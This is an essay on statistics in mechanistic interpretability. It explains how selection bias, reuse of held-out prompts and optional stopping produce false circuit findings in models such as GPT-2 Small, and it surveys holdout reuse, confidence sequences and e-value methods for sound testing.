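Choosing better inputs could help more than extra rounds of revision. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 models to give yes/no answers according to hidden decision trees, which used up to four of the ten facts in each input. A language model saw a trained model's answers to ten random inputs and had to predict its answers to others. A tree that uses four facts has 16 branches, and if all are equally likely, ten random inputs reach fewer than eight of them on average. On four-fact trees, the language model's accuracy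 was only 57% without information from inside the trained model and 61% with the best gradient method.

Zhong and colleagues note that random queries often miss informative branches and leave adaptive querying to future work. An agent that changed one fact at a time could probably learn more from ten inputs, but their results don't measure how much more. The gain may not be large, since Tomaszewski's informative-test rule did no better than random choice.

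### Counting tokens as well as forward passes

None of these four studies compares an agent with a scripted search at equal budget. The closest comparison is in *Pando*, where a simple program received the same ten answers as the language model and took a majority vote among decision trees that fitted them. When the models had not been trained to explain themselves, the program scored 77.1% and the language model 75.0%, a difference within the margin of error. The program had an advantage because it was built on the correct assumption that the rule was a decision tree. Neither method chose its own inputs.

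An equal-budget comparison also has to count the agent's own computation. HyVE used about 20 million tokens with Qwen-3-Coder, or 122,000 per component. Qwen-3-Coder uses about 3 billion parameters per token, roughly 24 times GPT-2 Small's total. If explaining one GPT-2 Small head took the same number of tokens, the agent's language model would use about as much compute as 200,000 GPT-2 Small forward passes on 15-token prompts, enough to sweep all 144 heads about seven times at 200 prompts per head. Reusing stored computation for repeated text would reduce this figure. The agent's share of the total would also be smaller for a much larger target model, because each forward pass takes more compute.

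Khan and colleagues' full benchmark cost $148 with Claude, $77 with GPT-5.4 and $34 with Gemini, or between $0.21 and $0.91 per component. InterpAgent used 13 language-model calls and about 17,000 tokens per feature, which cost 34 times as much as a one-shot label but less than a cent with GPT-4o mini. Open-ended research costs more. Zhong and colleagues had a coding agent spend about 25 hours improving a method that combined gradients with explanations elicited from the models. The agent ran 78 experiments for about $600. The final version of the method was only one or two percentage points more accurate than the best existing gradient method, a gain mostly within the margin of error.

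A fair comparison would also need a task that both methods can do, since an agent returns sentences rather than the numbers a script returns. One option is to give both the same total compute and have them predict the effects of interventions that neither has run. Until such results exist, it makes sense to use scripts to find and measure components, and agents for results that a fixed rule handles badly, such as a head that attends to the right token but has no effect when ablated.

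## How adaptive selection produces false findings

Scripts and agents both work from averages over a sample of prompts, and chance makes some of those averages look large even when no head matters. Three errors can turn this noise into a false finding:

- *Selection bias* is the overstatement of an effect that a researcher picked because it looked large.
- *Adaptive reuse* means letting the results on a set of prompts decide what to test next on the same prompts.
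- *Optional stopping* means ending a search when the result looks good.

One search can contain all three, but they distort the results by very different amounts.

### Picking the best of 144 useless heads

Suppose that none of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads has any average effect on some behaviour. Ablating a head still changes the logit difference on individual prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging over 50 prompts gives each head's estimated effect a standard error of 0.5/√50, or 0.071. If the estimates are independent, the largest will be about 2.6 standard errors above zero on average, so the best head will appear to have an effect of about 0.19.

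If the researcher had tested only that head, a result so far from zero would be convincing, because chance alone would produce one less than 1% of the time. But with 144 heads, about seven will pass at the usual 5% level by chance, and the probability that none will is below one in a thousand.

Selection also inflates estimates of real effects. Suppose a head has a true effect of 0.15, and the researcher keeps every head with an estimate above 0.20. This head passes only when the sample of prompts yields a large enough overestimate. That happens 24% of the time, and the estimate then averages 0.24. The bias is mainly a problem for heads near the cut-off. A head with a true effect of 0.5 passes almost every time, so its estimate has almost no bias.

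The same bias arises without an adaptive search when a researcher sweeps all 144 heads and singles out the one with the largest measured effect.

### Adding up the winners

A researcher who wants a circuit will keep more than one head. Suppose they keep every head with a positive estimate. That is about 72 heads, with an average estimate of 0.056, so the apparent total effect is

$$72 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \times 0.071 \approx 4.1$$

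The true total is still zero. For scale, the intact model's whole logit difference on the indirect object task is 3.56.

Ablating the 72 heads together on the same 50 prompts doesn't expose the mistake. If the heads' effects add up on each prompt, the joint ablation gives 4.1 again. Its standard error is only 0.60, so the result looks overwhelming. The same thing happens with smaller sets:

| Heads kept | Apparent joint effect | Standard errors from zero |
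|---|---:|---:|
| Best 1 | 0.19 | 2.6 |
| Best 5 | 0.76 | 4.8 |
| Best 12 | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| Best 26 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| All with positive estimates | 4.1 | 6.8 |

Selecting a set of heads overfits more than selecting a single head because the errors add up instead of cancelling. If the researcher had chosen 72 heads in advance, the high and low estimates would partly cancel, and the estimated joint effect would usually be within about 0.6 of zero. Keeping only the heads with positive estimates leaves only positive errors, so the bias grows roughly in proportion to the number of heads, while the standard error grows only with the square root of that number.

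Correcting for 144 comparisons would require a result about 3.6 standard errors from zero. The best single head falls short of that threshold, but every larger set in the table still passes. The correction covers only the 144 individual heads, whereas the researcher has in effect chosen among 2<sup>144</sup> possible sets.

The gap between the largest estimate and the sum of the positive estimates widens with the number of components. With the same noise in each of GPT-2 Small's 36,864 neurons, the best neuron would appear to have an effect of 0.30, not much more than the best head, while the positive estimates would add up to about 1,040. Effects in a real network couldn't add up to that much, but a greedy search can look successful with a far smaller total.

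The heads' estimates are unlikely to be independent, since they come from the same prompts. Positive correlation lowers the largest estimate on average. It doesn't change the expected sum of the positive estimates, but it makes that sum vary more from sample to sample.

### Reusing the same prompts

The joint ablation of the positive heads is an adaptive test, because the first 144 results decide which heads go into it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, worked out how much damage this kind of dependence can do. In their setting, an analyst estimates *k* averages from the same *n* samples, and every measurement lies between 0 and 1. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) gives the error for both cases, up to constant factors:

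$$\text{tests fixed in advance: } \sqrt{\frac{\log k}{n}} \qquad \text{naive adaptive reuse: up to } \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

Adaptive reuse is "naive" when the analyst reports plain averages without correcting for the reuse. To go from 144 tests to 288 without increasing the error, a researcher with a fixed list of tests needs about 14% more prompts, while one who uses naive adaptive reuse may need to double the number of prompts.

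Picking the best single head keeps the error within the smaller bound, because that head's test was on the original list. The error can be much larger when researchers use the results to assemble a set of heads and test that set, because that test was not on the list.

Dwork and colleagues give an example that works like the sum of positive heads. An analyst has *n* samples of *d* variables, all of them pure noise with an average of zero. The analyst finds the sign of each variable's sample average, flips the negative variables so that every average is positive, and adds them all up. After rescaling so that the combined variable has a standard deviation of 1, its average looks like

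$$\sqrt{\frac{2d}{\pi n}}$$

With 144 variables and 50 samples, this is 1.35 standard deviations, although the true average is zero. In the units of the heads example, it is 8.1, twice the earlier total, because flipping the negative estimates instead of dropping them keeps their errors in the sum.

A search can overfit by this much after only one round of adaptation. The larger rate is possible, but many adaptive searches do better. In the successive halving example, each round uses new prompts, so its measurements don't depend on the chance effects that helped a head survive the previous round. ACDC, by contrast, uses the same prompts to decide on every edge. It is more likely to delete an edge whose removal happens to do little damage on those prompts, so the finished circuit will tend to match the model better on them than on new ones.

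### Held-out prompts that influence the search

Setting some data aside protects a result only if the data play no part in choosing what to test. In an experiment by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, an analyst tries to predict a random label from 10,000 random variables. No method can be right more than 50% of the time. The analyst has 10,000 training examples and another 10,000 held-out ones, and proceeds in a way that looks careful:

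1. Measure each variable's correlation with the label on both sets.
2. Keep a variable only if the two correlations have the same sign and both exceed one standard error.
3. Take up to 500 of the remaining variables, starting with the strongest training correlations.
4. Let each one vote according to the sign of its correlation, and measure the accuracy of the combined vote.

The combined vote scored over 63% on both the training and the held-out examples. The held-out score was wrong because step 2 had already used the held-out data to choose variables.

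About 500 of the 10,000 variables pass step 2 by chance. Their held-out correlations average only 0.015, which is too small to notice in a single variable, but these small biases add up across the 500 variables and raise the accuracy from 50% to 63%. Dwork and colleagues add that cross-validation and bootstrap resampling would not have fixed the problem, because both would still use the same data to choose the variables and evaluate the result.

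A circuit search can give a misleading faithfulness score when the prompts used to measure the circuit also helped choose it. Suppose a researcher finds candidate heads on 100 prompts, drops those that fail to replicate on another 100, and then reports the circuit's faithfulness on that second set. The researcher needs a third set to measure faithfulness. They also need new prompts if they adjust a threshold or the circuit's size until the held-out score improves.

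Dwork and colleagues cite data-analysis competitions on Kaggle as evidence that people do overfit this way. Entrants can submit many models and see each one's score on a fixed test set. The organisers then rank the final entries on a second, unused test set, and comparing the two sets of scores often reveals substantial overfitting to the first test set.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose a researcher tests an attention head that has no effect. They check the running average of the measured effect after every 10 prompts, up to 50, and declare an effect as soon as the average is 1.96 standard errors from zero. A single check at the end would give a false positive 5% of the time, but checking five times raises that rate because the average can cross the threshold by chance at any of the checks.

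| Equally spaced checks | Chance that a useless head passes | Expected number among 144 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 7 |
| 5 | 14% | 20 |
| 10 | 19% | 28 |
| 20 | 25% | 36 |

If the researcher never has to stop, every useless head will eventually pass.

Stopping early also exaggerates effect sizes. To pass after 10 prompts, a head needs an average effect of at least 0.31 in either direction, compared with 0.14 after 50. The findings that took the fewest prompts therefore have the largest apparent effects, and a researcher could easily mistake them for the clearest ones.

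The same thing can happen over a whole search. A greedy search that stops the first time faithfulness reaches a target is likely to stop when the sample makes the circuit look better than it is. An agent that tries hypotheses until one passes can make the same mistake. If each of HyVE's three attempts at a hypothesis had an independent 5% chance of accepting a wrong one, the agent would accept a wrong explanation about 14% of the time. Dwork and colleagues list checking a stopping condition, choosing features and adjusting settings among the common ways of reusing held-out data.

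### How much circuits vary between samples

These calculations show what noise could do, but the amount of noise in real circuit searches has to be measured. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) first measured the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 Small separately for every prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

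Averaging removes much of this variation. An edge whose standard deviation equals its mean has a standard error of only 10% of that mean after 100 prompts. But when edges are selected for the circuit by applying a cut-off to their averages, a small change in an average can add or remove an edge.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the whole search with the gradient method EAP-IG on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B to see how much the circuits changed. They used 100 bootstrap samples (the original prompts resampled with replacement), newly generated prompts, and paraphrases of the original prompts. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.561 for bootstrap samples, 0.790 for new prompts and 0.799 for paraphrases.

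Those averages cover different tasks, since one task had no paraphrased version. It was also the task where GPT-2 Small's circuit had a single edge and never changed. These are the averages over the five combinations of model and task that have results for all three conditions:

| Difference between searches | Mean overlap | Prompts on which the circuit and model disagree |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bootstrap samples of the same prompts | 0.43 | 38% |
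| Newly generated prompts | 0.75 | 16% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

The bootstrap circuits varied most, which is surprising because an average over resampled prompts should vary about as much as an average over the same number of new ones. Llama-3.2-1B's circuits for indirect object identification disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap condition but only 15% with new prompts, so the conditions may have differed in some other way. It is therefore doubtful that the bootstrap figure shows how much a circuit would change if a researcher collected another dataset.

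Small differences between circuits also lower their overlap sharply when the circuits are tiny. Some of the Llama circuits had only six edges, and two six-edge circuits that share five edges have an overlap of 0.71.

All of this is sampling variability. The study doesn't test for selection bias, which would make a circuit score worse on new prompts than on the prompts used to find it. The two are related, because selection bias grows in proportion to the noise in the estimates.

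### Findings in random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of regions tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods produce similar false findings, and demonstrates this on the language model BERT after replacing its trained weights with random ones.

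The demonstration used 300 sentences from film reviews. For each layer, it correlated the main directions of variation in the activations with whether the review was positive. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level, as about one in 20 would be by chance. This is the simplest form of selection bias, and according to the paper, a standard correction for multiple comparisons should remove it.

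A *probe* (a simple classifier) trained on the same random network's activations also predicted the sentiment of unseen sentences better than chance, and such a correction wouldn't remove this result. Random layers scramble the input but preserve some information about which words it contained, and the probe could use that information to predict sentiment.

A larger experiment used 1,000 sentences to compare probes on trained BERT with probes on 100 random versions. Every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. When the probes identified parts of speech, only the middle layers of the trained model were reliably better than the random networks. The comparison with random networks shows how much of the result depends on training. Testing on new sentences wouldn't have revealed the problem, because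 a probe on a random network would succeed on those too.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests only probes, but cites other work that found explanations for random networks using circuit discovery and other causal methods. Head ablation could plausibly do the same. Removing a head from a random version of GPT-2 still changes the logits, so a search could well return a head with a repeatable effect in a model that can't do the task. It would be a mistake to call that head part of a mechanism for the task, even though the measurement would be correct.

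### Different inputs, different circuits

Circuits can also differ when the computation is the same. Makou and colleagues tested whether models process rare and common words differently. Their models had to continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words by copying the word that came next the first time. They ran ACDC searches under five input conditions, which were four bands of words grouped by their frequency in the training data and a mixed control. Repeated searches, each using new sequences, gave different but largely interchangeable circuits.

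When the researchers tested each circuit on the other bands, the edges specific to one band also helped on the rest. A core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. The circuits had looked specialised because they differed between bands and were consistently larger for rarer words. Makou and colleagues call this misleading pattern *phantom specialization*.

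To check that their method could detect real specialization, they also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Using direct ablations, they confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. When they applied the same procedure to those six models, they found that the circuits differed in function as well as structure.

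Redundancy causes phantom specialization. As with the OR gate, greedy deletion keeps only one of several interchangeable edges, and a small difference in the prompts can decide which. The surviving edges do work, so this isn't selection bias. The false finding comes later, if a researcher compares one circuit for rare words with one for common words and concludes that the model has two mechanisms. Repeating the search within each band guards against that mistake because it shows how much circuits differ when the type of input stays the same.

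The scoring method can hide these differences. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges, because much of the performance came from edges that the search had deleted.

### A selection that held up on new prompts

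*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* tests selection bias most directly of these four network studies. It used GPT-2 Small and a copying task in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and must supply the fourth. Before measuring any effects, it split 200 examples equally into a discovery set and a held-out set. It then ablated each of the 144 heads and picked the five whose removal most reduced the log-probability of the right word on the discovery set. These were heads 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0.

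On the held-out examples, removing one of the five lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average. The study compared this with 1,000 random sets of five heads, and with 1,000 sets that had the same number of heads from each layer but none of the chosen five:

| Heads | Mean held-out effect | Range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chosen on the discovery set | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 |
| Random | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
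| Random, from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

The first range is a 95% confidence interval, and the other two cover the middle 90% of the random sets. No random set matched the chosen heads. The rankings of all 144 heads on the two halves of the data correlated at 0.974, so noise had little influence on which heads ranked highest.

The evidence that these heads are specific to copying was much weaker. The study also measured their effect on arithmetic, which GPT-2 Small can't do, and subtracted it from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 for the chosen heads and averaged 0.011 for random sets, but 7.8% of random sets would be expected to have a difference at least as large as the chosen heads'. In a larger run with 500 examples, planned in advance, the chosen heads' difference fell to 0.056 and the expected share of random sets that would match or exceed it rose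 to 27.4%. The heads matter for copying, but they may matter for almost everything the model does, which is plausible for heads in the first two layers.

This is encouraging evidence about one kind of selection. The effects were large relative to the noise, and the study picked the top five from a fixed sweep. It measured heads one at a time, so it doesn't show whether a set built step by step would have held up. The other three studies don't compare adaptive with fixed selection either.

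A direct test would run an adaptive search and a fixed one on the same prompts, with the same number of forward passes, and measure how far each resulting circuit's score falls on new prompts. If the earlier calculations are a good guide, the score should fall further for the adaptive search, and the gap should grow with the number of choices that search makes on the same data.

### Errors that more prompts do not fix

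The noise described so far shrinks as the number of prompts grows. But a search can also fit the particular way the researcher ran the experiment, and adding more prompts of the same kind then reduces the uncertainty around a wrong estimate without correcting it.

Suppose a head has an effect of 0.30 on sentences of the form "John gave a drink to" and none on nine other ways of phrasing the task. Its average effect over all ten is 0.03. A researcher who tests only the first template gets 0.30, with a standard error of 0.07 from 50 prompts or 0.007 from 5,000.

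Searching makes this worse, because the researcher also selects for heads that happen to suit the template. Suppose each of 144 heads has an average effect of zero over all possible templates, but its effect varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.1. With one template, the best head appears to have an effect of 0.26, even with unlimited prompts. Spreading the prompts over ten templates reduces this to 0.08.

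For the tasks that Méloux and colleagues studied, the wording of prompts seems to matter less than the choice of method. Circuits varied no more under paraphrasing than with newly generated prompts. But on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, EAP-IG gave a circuit of 20 edges when it blended the two inputs and one of five edges when it blended activations. The two circuits shared only one edge, yet they disagreed with the full model on 11% and 10% of prompts, respectively.

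For the same model and task, however, replacing activations with means instead of values from corrupted prompts did not change the 20-edge circuit. Across 330 circuits for the date-range task, the searches selected only 464 of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges in total, though the methods differed in which of those edges they kept.

Even the strength of an intervention can change the result. Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings. Adding more noise changed which components the search identified. They point out that changing the noise level also changes the question being asked, since the components that respond to a small disturbance may differ from those that respond to a large one.

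The output measure can have as much influence, as van Breda and Acar's two circuits for the logarithm showed. Testing on new expressions revealed how differently the circuits behaved, but a researcher couldn't use those tests to determine which measure suited their claim. A researcher who tries several measures and reports the one with the clearest result also adds selection bias.

Testing on new prompts can also miss a programming error. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* describes code that was meant to ablate one head but zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed the heads together. The effects it measured correlated at 0.057 with those of correct ablation, and the two versions shared none of their top five heads. The faulty code makes the same error on every prompt, so its results could replicate on held-out data.

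## Intervals and tests that survive adaptive search

The simplest way to avoid selection bias is to search on one set of prompts, freeze the result, and test it once on held-out prompts. The search can be as adaptive as the researcher likes, because none of its choices depend on the held-out prompts. The 72 useless heads from the last section seemed to have a joint effect of 4.1 on the search prompts, but their measured effect on new prompts would average zero.

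To freeze the result, the researcher has to fix the output measure, the replacement values and the standard for success beforehand, as well as the list of heads.

### The price of a held-out test

Suppose each prompt gives a score between 0 and 1, such as the recovery from patching a circuit. Let θ be the true average score and θ̂ the average over *n* independent prompts. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

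$$|\hat\theta - \theta| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 95% confidence and a half-width of 0.05, *n* has to be at least ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²), or 738 prompts. This sample size is enough for one frozen circuit whose result is checked once.

Covering all 144 heads at once takes a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% error equally among them. Contrastive hierarchical ablation did not use this kind of correction. With the correction, each head needs 1,732 prompts, or 249,408 patched passes in total, nearly nine times as many as the sweep at 200 prompts per head. If the search narrows the heads to a frozen shortlist of ten, the correction has to cover only those ten. Each then needs 1,199 prompts, or about 12,000 patched passes in total.

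Hoeffding's inequality makes no assumption about how the scores vary within their range, so its intervals are often wider than necessary. If recovery had a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts, an interval based on the normal distribution would reach the same half-width with about 62 prompts. That interval is approximate, however, and like Hoeffding's, it is valid only if the researcher fixes *n* in advance.

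### Using held-out prompts more than once

A researcher with few prompts may want to test a circuit, revise it and test again on the same held-out set. Dwork and colleagues designed the *reusable holdout* for this. The researcher can study the search data freely but can reach the held-out data only through a program, which works as follows:

1. The researcher submits a score to check, such as the accuracy of a new circuit, and the program averages it over both sets.
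2. If the two averages are close, the program returns the search average. The researcher learns only that the result held up.
3. If they are far apart, the program returns the held-out average with some random noise added, and deducts one from a budget for overfitted results.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The cut-off for "close" also includes random noise. These measures limit how much the researcher can learn about the particular held-out examples, and so how closely later choices can fit them.

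Dwork and colleagues applied this to their experiment with random labels, in which ordinary reuse had given an accuracy of 63%. With a cut-off of 0.04, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 percentage points of the true 50%. In a second experiment, 20 of the 10,000 variables were related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

In theory, the number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number that overfit grows more slowly than the square of that size. But the constants are large. For 144 checks, each accurate to within 0.05 at 95% confidence, and a budget of one overfitted result, the formula gives about 5.7 million held-out prompts. Dwork and colleagues don't intend the settings in their proof for direct use, and their experiments used looser settings with 10,000 held-out examples.

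Far fewer prompts are needed if the researcher sees only yes/no answers. In a variant called SparseValidate, the researcher learns only whether each result passed, and the program stops after a set number of failures. With 144 checks, of which at most two can fail, there are only about 10,300 possible histories of earlier answers. A Bonferroni correction over every check and every history then requires about 3,600 held-out prompts for a half-width of 0.05. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also proposes releasing only yes/no answers, and suggests using its method to confirm hypotheses before publication.

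For indirect object identification, a template can generate as many new sentences as the researcher needs, so using a fresh held-out set is simpler than any of these schemes. Reusing held-out data is more attractive when people have to write or grade each prompt.

### Scores with a stated target

Holding out prompts doesn't allow a researcher to watch the held-out average and stop when it looks good. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides intervals that do. The method (CIF for short) evaluates explanations that already exist, and it starts by writing the score as an average over two distributions:

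$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D,\; I \sim \Pi}\left[Y(X, I)\right]$$

*D* is the distribution of prompts, Π is the distribution of interventions, and *Y* is a score between 0 and 1 for one intervention on one prompt. The researcher applies the same intervention every time to test one fixed circuit, but draws a new one each time to test how well a simplified model predicts the effects of many interventions.

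For patching, *Y* is the normalised recovery, clipped to [0, 1]. For a simplified model, *Y* measures its disagreement with the original network, and fidelity is 1 − θ.

### Intervals that allow repeated checking

An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size chosen in advance. A *confidence sequence* gives an interval after every sample, and there is a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The researcher can therefore check at any time and stop for any reason.

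One way to build such a sequence is to divide the allowed error among all possible sample sizes. Asiaee allots 6δ/(π²*n*²) to each sample size *n*, so that the total is δ, and applies Hoeffding's inequality at each size. After 738 prompts, the half-width is 0.109 instead of 0.05, and reaching 0.05 takes 4,172 prompts. Even if a circuit had perfect recovery on every prompt, certifying that its average recovery is above 0.90 would take 889 prompts.

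The second construction needs far fewer samples because it takes account of how much the scores vary. It treats each possible average *m* as a claim to bet against. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each new score:

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\left(1 + \lambda_t(Y_t - m)\right)$$

The bet λ<sub>*t*</sub> can depend on earlier scores but not on the current one. It is positive if the gambler expects a score above *m* and negative if the gambler expects one below. If *m* is the true average, every bet is fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The 95% interval therefore contains every *m* whose capital is still below 20.

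Suppose a circuit's recovery is 0.97 on every prompt and the researcher bets against an average of 0.90. Asiaee caps bets at 0.5, so the capital grows by at most 0.5 × 0.07, or 3.5%, per prompt and takes at least 88 prompts to pass 20. If the scores varied a lot, some bets would lose and the capital would grow more slowly.

Asiaee applied both constructions to circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, with up to 2,000 samples each. These are the numbers of samples needed to certify that average recovery is above 0.90 or 0.95:

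| Circuit | Average recovery | 0.90, betting | 0.95, betting | 0.90, Hoeffding |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 heads | 0.964 | 110 | 840 | over 2,000 |
| 7 heads | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 | over 2,000 |
| 9 heads | 0.970 | 104 | 413 | 1,973 |
| 11 heads | 0.971 | 104 | 369 | 1,954 |
| 13 heads | 0.972 | 102 | 357 | 1,875 |

The betting method certified the 13-head circuit at 0.90 with about an eighteenth of the samples that Hoeffding needed. After 2,000 samples, the betting intervals had a half-width of about 0.005, compared with 0.070 for Hoeffding.

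The 3-head circuit needed only eight more samples than the 13-head one. Its three heads are the name movers, whose clean outputs already contain the right name, so restoring them restores most of the answer. As the comparison of noising and denoising showed, the heads that determine which name to copy appear to contribute almost nothing under this kind of test. A narrow interval around high recovery is therefore not evidence that a circuit is complete.

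A researcher can also compare two circuits by running both on the same prompts and interventions and building a confidence sequence for the difference. Asiaee did this for two compressed versions of an image classifier and estimated a difference of 0.033. The interval's half-width was 0.067 with the Hoeffding method and 0.016 with the betting method, so only the betting interval excluded zero.

### Sampling towards failures

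Once some interventions have exposed errors in an explanation, a researcher may want to try more like them. A plain average of the results would then overstate how often the explanation fails. CIF corrects for this with *importance weighting*, which gives less weight to results from interventions the sampler was unusually likely to choose.

At each step, the researcher draws the intervention from a mixture:

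$$q_t = (1-\alpha)\,\Pi + \alpha\,\tilde q_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{\Pi(I_t)}{q_t(I_t)} \le \frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

Here *q̃<sub>t</sub>* is any distribution that favours likely failures, α is its share of the mixture, and *w<sub>t</sub>* is the weight on the result. The researcher can update *q̃<sub>t</sub>* using all earlier results but must fix it before seeing the current score. Because a share 1 − α of the draws always comes from Π, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). Without that cap, a single failure in a rarely sampled part of the distribution could dominate the average.

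Suppose a researcher uses an explanation of the circuit to predict whether GPT-2 Small will still prefer the right name after the ablation of one head. The score is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and Π gives each of the 144 heads the same probability, 0.0069. The researcher suspects that the explanation is wrong about negative head 10.7, so *q̃* gives that head a probability of one half. With α = 0.3, the probability of testing head 10.7 is

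$$q = 0.7 \times 0.0069 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.155$$

The weight is 0.0069/0.155, or 0.045. Suppose the weighted average after 99 tests is 0.100, and test 100 is on head 10.7 and finds a wrong prediction. The new average is

$$0.100 + \frac{0.045 \times 1 - 0.100}{100} = 0.0994$$

The estimated failure rate falls slightly, even though the test found a failure. The sampler chooses head 10.7 about 22 times as often as Π would, so each failure there has a weight of about 1/22. A wrong prediction for a head to which *q̃* assigns zero probability would have a weight of 1.43 and raise the average to 0.113.

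### Why this helps find failures more than it helps certify

In this example, the mixture tests head 10.7 about once every six or seven draws, instead of once every 144. This greatly reduces the number of draws needed to collect examples of a suspected failure. Certifying that failures are rare does not get the same reduction, because the researcher has to rule them out across all of Π, and only some of the mixture's draws go toward covering Π as a whole.

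The weights also slow certification. Betting requires scores between 0 and 1, so CIF divides the weighted scores by their largest possible weight, which is 1.43 when α = 0.3. This scales down the threshold too, so to certify a failure rate below 0.10, the gambler has to bet against 0.07. If no test fails, the capital grows by 3.5% per test instead of 5%, and reaches 20 after 88 tests instead of 62.

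Asiaee measured how many samples it took to certify that a compressed network agreed with the original, which recognises handwritten digits. The compressed network kept the 256 of 512 hidden units whose activations varied most. Each test swapped some units' activations with their values from another image and checked whether both networks still gave the same answer. Certifying at least 90% agreement took 64 samples with plain sampling and 131 with a mixture that favoured units with large outgoing weights.

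In a further comparison, a third sampler updated its mixture every 100 samples to favour units that had been involved in failures. These are median sample counts over five runs:

| Task | Plain | Fixed mixture | Updated mixture |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Show that agreement is below 70% | 88 | 201 | 118 |
| Certify that agreement is at least 90% | 1,217 | 1,708 | 3,800 |

Plain sampling had the lowest median for both tasks, although the updated mixture was faster in three of the five runs on the first task. So the results show only that adapting does less harm when agreement is low. One reason is that when failures are common and predictable, the sampler collects many failures with small weights instead of a few with large ones. The weighted scores then vary less, which speeds up the bets. When failures are rare, the updated mixture has few to learn from and probably adapts to some that happened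 by chance. Asiaee has no formal result explaining the difference.

A smaller α reduces the penalty. With the fixed mixture, the median number of samples needed to certify 90% agreement was 64 at α = 0, 121 at α = 0.3 and 255 at α = 0.7, over three runs each. The GPT-2 results all used plain sampling, so there is no direct evidence yet that adaptive sampling helps with transformer circuits.

### Coverage and limits

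Asiaee also checked how often the intervals contain the true value, using 500 runs of up to 2,000 samples on the digit network. In the harshest condition, the run checked the interval every 10 samples and stopped the first time it excluded a chosen value:

| Stated confidence | Coverage with betting | Coverage with Hoeffding |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.99 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| 0.95 | 0.966 | 1.000 |
| 0.90 | 0.930 | 1.000 |

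The coverage of 0.930 is for the 90% intervals, so it is above the stated level. The betting intervals are narrower because their error rate is closer to the maximum allowed.

The guarantee covers one average, with its score and both distributions chosen in advance. If a researcher certifies 20 circuits and reports the best, the individual intervals don't account for that selection.

The result also depends heavily on the intervention distribution. The compressed digit network had 99.0% agreement when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 68.9% when the chance was 50%. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several distributions, from weak to strong interventions. The choice of score mattered less under weak interventions, but with a 50% chance of swapping, one compressed network had a fidelity of 0.674 measured by whether the answers matched and 0.578 measured by KL divergence,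 and the intervals didn't overlap.

Clipping the recovery changes its average too. Suppose patching a head gives a recovery of 0.1 on half the prompts and −0.1 on the other half. Its average effect is zero, but clipping turns the negative values into zeros and raises the average to 0.05. With enough prompts, a researcher could certify a positive clipped recovery for a head with no average effect. To test whether a head has any effect, it is better to limit recovery to the range from −1 to 1 and rescale it to 0 to 1, so that no effect corresponds to 0.5. Clipping at 1 also hides patches that overshoot the clean behaviour.

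### Testing many heads with e-values

A Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false finding among all the heads. A researcher screening heads for a follow-up study may accept a few false findings if they make up a small share of the heads selected. The *false discovery rate* is the expected value of that share.

The standard way to control the false discovery rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The researcher sorts the *p*-values of *K* tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th *p*-value is at most α*k*/*K* (where α is now the target rate), and accepts the first *k* findings. Makou and colleagues used the procedure across five models when they repeated their specialisation tests on subject–verb agreement, and only Pythia-410M passed. The guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in a particular sense. Tests of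 heads that share prompts and compensate for one another may not meet that condition.

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, remove it by replacing *p*-values with *e-values*. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if there is no effect. The gambler's capital in CIF is an example, so large values are evidence against the claim that the gambler bets on being false. Their procedure, *e-BH*, sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and accepts the first *k*, for the largest *k* that satisfies

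$$e_{[k]} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha k}$$

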